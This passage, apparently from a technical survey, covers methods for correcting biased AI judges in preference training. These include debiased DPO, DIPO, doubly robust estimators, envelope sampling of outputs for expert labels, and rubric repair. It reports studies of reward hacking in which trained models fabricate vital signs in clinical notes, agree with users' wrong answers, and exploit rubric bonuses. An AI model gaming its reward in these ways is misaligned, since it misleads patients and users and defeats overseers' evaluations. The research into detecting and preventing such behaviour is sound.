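(1/N)·Σ ℓ(ẑ) + (1/n)·Σ w·(ẑ − z)·h.

Pairs on which the judge and the human agree add nothing to the correction. If the judge preferred the first response and the human preferred the second, the correction pushes h down. Ordinary DPO on the judge's labels would set σ(h) = 0.3 for a group of similar pairs in which the judge prefers the first response 30% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The correction adds −0.3·h to the average loss, which moves the minimum to σ(h) = 0.6, the human rate.

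In the simplified form, the ordinary loss cannot fall below zero, but the correction is linear in h and has no lower limit. A flexible policy could therefore keep lowering the loss by making h extreme on the few human-labelled pairs where the judge was wrong. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards, but in practice a developer would have to limit training.

Xia and colleagues bound how much true reward the resulting policy loses compared with the best policy that DPO could reach with unlimited human labels. Let ν be the rate at which judge and human disagree, v the complexity of the set of possible policies, and ε a lower limit on the reference policy's probability of any response. Up to a constant, the loss is at most

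(1/(βε))·[(v/N)^¼ + (v·ν/n)^¼ + √ν·(error in w)].

A more accurate judge reduces both the number of human labels needed and the damage from inaccurate weights. Under stronger conditions, the fourth roots become square roots. The bound is much too loose to use for planning, because ε is extremely small for language models. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability below 10⁻³⁰.

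The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's, minus a KL penalty. At each step the current policy and the reference policy write new responses, and the judge compares them. The developer then subtracts the judge's estimated bias, the average over human-labelled pairs of

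(ẑ − z)·π(y₁)·π0(y₂)/(p_H(y₁)·p_H(y₂)),

taken over both orders of the pair. These weights change whenever the policy does, whereas the weights in debiased DPO stay fixed.

DIPO's regret bound limits how far the final policy falls short of the best one in the probability that people prefer it. The bound includes terms for incomplete optimisation and the effect of the KL penalty, as well as sampling errors of order √(v/n) for the human labels and √(log T/N) for the judge's comparisons, where T is the number of training steps and N the number of prompts per step. It also includes the product of the error in the weights and the error in the judge, which is zero if the weights are exact, even if the judge is biased.

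### Results with deliberately biased judges

Xia and colleagues tested both methods with judges they had deliberately biased. When the task was to write positive film reviews, the judge favoured the first response if the two were close. For summaries it favoured the longer one, and for dialogue it favoured the response to which its own model assigned a higher probability. Target labels came from a sentiment model for the reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks, and the judges agreed with them on 63 to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the data had target labels. GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training, provided a second evaluation.

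The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model for reviews and against dataset responses for the other tasks. "Mixed labels" means training on both the judge's labels and the target labels without a correction.

| Method | Reviews | Summaries (Haiku) | Summaries (GPT) | Dialogue (Haiku) | Dialogue (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 83.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 53.8 |
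| Debiased DPO | 86.8 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| DPO, all target labels | 89.9 | 81.6 | 77.2 | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| Online IPO, mixed labels | 70.2 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| DIPO | 73.5 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| DIPO+ | 86.8 | 75.8 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 57.6 |
| IPO, all target labels | 89.5 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 63.6 | 59.1 |

Debiased DPO closed 55% of the gap between mixed labels and all target labels for reviews, and about 30% for summaries and dialogue as judged by Haiku. The dialogue results are less certain because each figure has a margin of about 1.9 points, and the margins do not include differences between training runs. With target labels for 10% of the summaries, debiased DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO with 30%.

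DIPO+ adds to DIPO a term that uses only the target labels. At the default setting, this term has the same effect on the ideal objective as halving the KL weight β, so much of DIPO+'s advantage over DIPO may come from weaker regularisation. The main comparisons do not include a policy trained only on the target labels, so they do not show how much the biased judge's labels contributed.

The density-ratio weights contributed little. Without them, debiased DPO still won 74.0% of the summary comparisons judged by Haiku, so most of its improvement over 71.8% came from subtracting the judge's error. The researchers limited DIPO's weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, and a wider range lowered the win rates. The theory assumes unlimited weights, so these experiments do not directly test DIPO's guarantee.

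### Doubly robust methods

DIPO builds on an estimator from *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Statisticians call an estimator doubly robust if it combines two models and, with enough data, gives the right answer when either one is correct. In this estimator, one model predicts which response people will prefer, and the other gives the probability of each response under the policy that wrote the labelled data. The estimator takes the first model's predictions and adds an average of their errors on the labelled pairs, weighted using the second model's probabilities. This average removes the bias in the predictions if the weights are correct, and the errors average out to zero if the predictions are correct, whatever the weights are.

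When neither model is perfect, the bias depends on the product of their errors. For example, a weight error of 0.2 and a prediction error of 0.1 contribute 0.02 to the bias. In Xu and colleagues' bounds for other methods, PPO's loss depends directly on the error in the reward model, and DPO's on the error in the reference policy. This estimator's advantage disappears if both models are poor. In a simulation with film reviews, it was accurate when either model was correct, but when both were wrong, adding labelled pairs beyond 800 hardly improved it.

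On summarisation, a GPT-4o judge preferred summaries from the policies trained this way to those from seven variants of DPO in 57.5 to 98.5% of comparisons. The reference model in this task differed from the one that had written the labelled responses. On dialogue, the version that used a Bradley–Terry model beat PPO 57% of the time but was only about as good as DPO.

Double robustness still requires coverage. The proofs assume an upper limit on the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, and the implementation clips large ratios. Landesberg and Narayan also tested doubly robust estimators, which ranked policies no better than calibrated scores on new replies did. The policies overlapped so little that the weighted term mostly added noise.

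### When a correction lapses

Reweighting is more promising in debiased DPO than in the study of five policies. In that study, the weights had to produce a complete estimate of a new policy's quality from old replies. In debiased DPO, they multiply only the judge's mistakes, so they matter less when the judge is good. They also connect two fixed sources of data, so they do not get worse during training. But the corrected loss covers only the pairs in the judge's dataset. The gold reward model experiments showed that DPO can move probability to responses outside its data, where neither the judge's labels nor the correction has any effect.

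Weights that change with the policy avoid this limitation in principle, but they need labelled examples of what the new policy writes. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 replies written before training, of which 1% are flattering. The judge overrates flattery by 2 points and makes no other mistakes. After training, half of the policy's replies are flattering, so the judge's average error is 1 point.

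| Correction | Estimated error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels, no weights | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Old labels, weights limited to 0.8–1.25 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Old labels, full weights | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 100 labels on new replies | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The correction is precise without large weights, but it misses nearly all of the error. Full weights make it correct on average, but the result then depends on about ten flattering replies. If only one old reply in 10,000 had been flattering, the sample would contain none 90% of the time, and the estimated error would then be zero. Full weights are therefore practical only for small policy changes or short outputs. Landesberg and Narayan recommend them only if at least 70% of the old replies are typical of the new policy.

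Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the comparisons used to train a reward model. A reward model too simple to match human judgement everywhere fits best where it has the most data. If it is fitted to the first policy's responses, it can therefore be wrong about a later policy's responses, even with unlimited labels. Their method trains the policy for a while, refits the reward model with more weight on responses typical of the current policy, and repeats. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%.

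Little of this gain can have come from full reweighting, because the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the complete method reached 71.7%. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) used a related approach, adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO, and also improved true reward.

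A policy can pass the mean-residual test and still become overrated in the next round of training. Let the calibrated score f be the reward, so that e = f − r*. By the covariance formula, a further round of training that starts from policy π changes the average error by about

Cov_π(e, f)/β.

In the earlier example, passing replies were overrated by 10 points and failing ones underrated by 10, so the average error was zero. If half the replies to every prompt pass, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Training at β = 0.5 makes passing replies more common, which raises the average error to about 5 points.

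This would not happen if f had only Berkson error on every prompt. But training can change which replies earn a high score, as in the earlier example of padded replies. The policy can also produce replies that score higher than any in the labelled sample. The calibration curve has no data in that range, and Landesberg and Narayan keep it flat there.

The judge may change too. Mozer notes that providers often update their models without notice, so the judge that scored the labelled sample may not be the one scoring new replies. A developer who relies on a correction during training therefore needs to periodically collect new human labels on the current policy's replies and have the current judge score those same replies.

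## Clinical notes with invented vital signs: choosing which outputs experts should label

A developer with a small budget for expert labels can choose which outputs the experts read. Dandapanthula and colleagues studied this choice with a language model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctor visits. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness, with up to two points for each of nine sections, including vital signs. In one visit, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The model wrote a note with invented readings, including a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three others, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18.

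A policy already trained on the judge wrote that note. Before that training, only 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented values, so a random sample of eight notes would include one of these about 12% of the time. Commercial tools make similar mistakes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a hospital trial of software that drafts notes, 47% of surveyed staff reported invented content, including weights and blood pressures.

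### A bound on the loss

Suppose experts label outputs drawn from a distribution q. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains the policy on the corrected score r̂. Let e be the error that remains in r̂. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the trained policy's regret, its loss in true reward minus the KL price, satisfies

regret ≤ (1/(2β))·C·Var_q(e).

The factor 1/(2β) grows as optimisation gets stronger. Var_q(e) is the variance of the remaining error on outputs drawn from the labelled distribution q, and a good correction makes it small. The coverage factor C is the largest value of π_t(y)/q(y) over all outputs y and all policies π_t on the path between the trained policy and the ideal one. If the trained policy writes some output 40% of the time, and that output makes up 0.1% of q, C is at least 400.

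The proof starts from the exact integral given earlier for the loss, (1/β)·∫₀¹ (1 − t)·Var_t(e) dt. No output is more than C times as common under π_t as under q, so Var_t(e) is at most C·Var_q(e). Taking this constant out of the integral leaves ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt, which is one half.

In the earlier example with three responses, the exact loss at β = 0.25 was 0.42. With q equal to the reference policy, C is 3.7 and the variance of the error is 0.19, so the bound is 1.4. The bound is loose, but unlike the simple variance formula, it can't be lower than the exact loss.

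### The envelope distribution

The developer can't calculate C, because the ideal policy depends on the unknown true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider a set of rewards that might be correct. For each output, they take the highest probability that any policy trained on a reward in the set would give it. These maxima form the envelope, and dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a distribution to sample from.

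Suppose only two outputs are possible, and the trained policy might write the first anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time. Each output's maximum probability is 0.9, so the envelope gives each a probability of one half, and the coverage factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Labelling outputs from a policy that writes the second only 10% of the time would give a coverage factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

No distribution has a smaller worst-case coverage factor than the envelope, which Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 for data compression. For any distribution q, the largest ratio of the maxima to q is at least the average ratio under q, which is Z. The envelope achieves this lower bound because its ratio is Z everywhere.

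For the set of possible rewards, the researchers take all those close to the original judge. The difference from the judge's score may have a standard deviation of at most M over the outputs of π_j, the policy trained on the original judge, and a range of at most S. If π_j writes an output with probability s, the envelope before normalising is

s/(s + (1 − s)·exp(−σ/β)), where σ = min{M/√(s(1 − s)), S}.

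This formula comes from the extreme case, in which the reward adds σ to the judge's score for that one output and changes nothing else. The formula requires no human labels because a developer can calculate s from the model's token probabilities.

To sample from the envelope, the developer draws outputs from π_j and accepts each with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs. If S/β = 4 and the limit M has no effect, an output that π_j produces half the time has a 4% chance of acceptance, while one that it produces once in a thousand draws has a 95% chance. This sampling can be very slow when S/β is large, and in one simulation it would have taken 13 million draws to accept a single output. The alternative is to train a policy on the judge's score plus a bonus for rare outputs, but so far this has worked only in small problems where the researchers could list every output.

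The guarantee requires the true reward and the corrected score to each stay within two limits, M and S, of the original judge's score. S limits the largest difference, so checking it would mean finding the judge's worst errors over all possible outputs. M limits an average, but a labelled sample can miss the rare, large errors that dominate that average. A developer who already knew where those errors were would have little need for the method.

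A developer can ensure that the assumption holds by choosing large limits, but the guarantee then becomes too loose to be useful. The notes experiment used scores between 0 and 1, for which M = 1 and S = 2 are always enough. With its settings of β = 0.1, S of at least 2 and a target acceptance rate of 80%, the coverage factor is at least 0.8·exp(20), or about 390 million, whereas the regret can never exceed 2. The envelope also minimises only C, although the variance in the bound depends on q too. The evidence for using it on language models therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

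### Twenty rare bad outputs

A simplified case shows how much the choice of q can matter. One output is good, with a true reward of 0, and K outputs are bad, each with a true reward of −1. The judge scores the good output 0 and each bad one γ > 0. The reference policy produces bad outputs with total probability ε, split equally among them. Labeling an output corrects the judge's score for that output only.

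When K = 20, ε = 1%, γ = 2 and β = 0.25, training without labels raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 97%. If experts label 19 of the 20 bad outputs, the policy produces the remaining one 60% of the time. If they label all 20, the share of bad outputs falls to 0.02%.

| Source of the labelled outputs | Chance of drawing a given bad output | Average number of labels to find all 20 |
|---|---|---|
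| Reference policy | 0.05% | 7,200 |
| Policy trained on the original judge | 4.8% | 74 |
| Envelope | 4.8% | 76 |
| Bad outputs only | 5% | 72 |

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove the general result that, under strong optimisation, the envelope needs on the order of K·log K labels, and no independent sampling method can do better. Sampling from the reference policy takes about 1/ε times as many.

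The envelope does well here partly because there is only one good output. It favours every rare output, so it also uses labels on harmless ones. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated to different degrees, the envelope removed more than 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there was one good output, but needed 64 labels when there were thirteen. Real language models have a vast number of harmless rare outputs. But correcting a real judge usually changes its scores for many similar outputs at once, which can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

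### Eight labelled notes

The main experiment used transcripts from ACI-Bench, a public dataset that Yim, Fu and colleagues introduced in *Aci-bench* (2023) for testing automatic note-writing. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the judge was the larger Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, stood in for physicians, rating each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counting invented numbers.

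A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, which came from the reference policy in one arm and from the envelope in the other. The researchers used each revised judge to rank the same pool of notes from the reference policy, then trained a policy on those rankings with DPO. They repeated the whole procedure three times. The table shows the results after 128 training updates.

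| | Before training | Rubric revised with reference-policy notes | Rubric revised with envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness, rated by the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The two trained policies differed in quality by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). With the envelope, quality rose only from 0.651 to 0.658, too little to show that training improved the notes, so the envelope's advantage was in avoiding damage. After 32 updates the two policies were about equal, so a short test would have missed the problem.

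The revised rubrics suggest how the damage occurred. In one repetition, the rubric based on ordinary notes included a warning against inventing readings. But it generally limited a section with a false claim to one point and gave zero to a note with no vital signs, so a note with invented vital signs could still score higher than one with none. The rubric based on envelope notes gave zero for any invented set of readings.

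The size of the effect is uncertain. One repetition produced 26 of the 38 badly fabricated notes in the reference-policy arm. The researchers also kept the labelled notes and rubrics from another repetition and trained twice more with different random seeds, for 64 updates each. In those runs, 15 of 128 notes in the reference-policy arm had three or more invented values, compared with 10 of 128 in the envelope arm. An earlier experiment with older models supports the main result, with a rate of 17.4% with labels on ordinary notes and 0.2% with labels on envelope notes, but the researchers ran it only once.

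No physician rated any of the notes. AI judges can agree well with clinicians. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in healthcare, describes one whose agreement on summaries of medical records was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (2026) cautions that agreement may vary with the task, model and prompt. Counting numbers that don't appear in a transcript is fairly mechanical, so the fabrication rates are probably more reliable than the quality scores. GPT-5.6 Terra and the model that rewrote the rubrics may also share preferences, which could make the corrections look better than they would to physicians.

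### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A second experiment removed the uncertainty introduced by rewriting rubrics and by training. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only that answer or the correct one. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true reward. Because there were only two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the optimal policy exactly.

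The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time at first and 37.7% of the time after optimisation against the original judge at β = 0.25. The 58 questions had 116 answers to label.

| Source of the labelled answers | Error after 64 labels | Error after 256 labels | Average draws to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 37.4% | 33.5% | More than 14,000 |
| Policy trained on the original judge | 22.7% | 4.8% | 1,055 |
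| Envelope | 20.3% | 2.1% | 450 |

Labelling the reference policy's answers was nearly useless because 97% of them were correct. The envelope's answers were wrong half the time. Gaps in the labels did more harm under stronger optimisation. At β = 0.125, the error was still 47% with 64 envelope labels.

### Labelling the trained policy's own outputs

The simplest way to find what a judge overrates is to train a policy on it and label what that policy writes. Iterated retraining of a reward model does this in every round. In the notes experiment, this method worked at least as well as the envelope. After 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs when the labeled notes came from the reference policy, 4 when they came from the envelope, and 1 when they came from the policy trained on the original judge. The last arm also had the highest average quality, 0.680 compared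 with 0.666 for the envelope, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The two methods had 17 of their 24 notes in common. The researchers had chosen S so that sampling would accept about 80% of π_j's notes, which kept the envelope close to π_j. The experiment is therefore good evidence for labelling outputs from a policy trained on the judge, but not for giving rare outputs extra weight.

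That weight matters more when the judge overrates some bad outputs much more than others. In one simulation, the judge gave four equally bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 0.5, the policy trained on these scores wrote the first output more than 99% of the time, so labels on the policy's outputs corrected little besides the first score. After 64 labels the regret was still above 3.4, compared with about 4 without labels and less than 0.2 with envelope labels. A developer could also correct the first error, retrain and find the next, but each correction would require another training run. Labels on outputs from π_j can also miss good outputs that the judge underrates, because training makes the policy less likely to write them.

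Other methods allocate labels to cases where the reward model is unsure. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) frames the problem as choosing which situations to label, within a fixed budget, so that the policy trained on the labels earns the most true reward. Uncertainty, like disagreement within an ensemble, may not reveal an error that the reward model makes consistently, such as giving full marks to notes with invented vital signs.

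### Errors in rubrics

The completeness judge failed partly because its rubric rewarded notes for including vital signs, whether or not they were true. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of failure from mistakes in applying a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge to decide which rubric criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models checked the judges' decisions.

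With the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied a claim, or mentioned roughly the right topic.

A stronger judge did not fix the rubrics themselves. The panel compared the model's medical answers from before training with its answers from after training with the strong judge. Using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Criteria that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, probably because it is easier to list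 what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test whether changing this balance would help.

The paper also proposes a way to decide, without a panel, when to stop training. The method is to sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. But because the panel applied the same rubrics, the method can't detect what the rubrics omit.

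Developers can try to improve the rubrics before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that accuracy matters most among the highest-scoring responses. In their model, learned rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. After training at β = 0.1, 63% of the policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores and less than 0.01% from the bottom tenth, so errors near the top affect most of what the policy writes.

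The reference policy rarely produces top responses, so Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models. A language model compared the two highest-scoring responses to a prompt and added criteria to the rubric that distinguished them, then repeated this with other pairs. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger version of the model rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones, and overoptimisation started later. The refined rubrics were still poor at comparing strong responses, agreeing with the final judge on 48% of such pairs, up from 40%, with ties counted as errors. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results.

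This approach needs no expert labels, but excellent answers may not contain the faults that a weaker policy will learn to exploit. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, pairs of weaker responses led to new penalties and corrections of errors more often than pairs of stronger ones. A developer could use strong answers to refine what the rubric rewards, and use outputs from a policy trained on the judge to find what the rubric should penalise.

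*RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. This may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it cannot add a missing penalty for false claims.

How soon a policy finds a flaw also affects where labels are most useful. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bonus to an AI judge's score for features such as particular words, blessings or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings, each with one such bonus. In six of them, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began within 120 steps for the three features that were most common in good answers relative to bad ones,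 and after more than 450 steps for the two with the weakest link to good answers.

In the other two settings the policy never exploited the bonus, perhaps because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for it to discover. The envelope's theory assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but real training stops earlier. A developer with few labels may therefore do better to use them on outputs from a trial run about as long as the planned training run.
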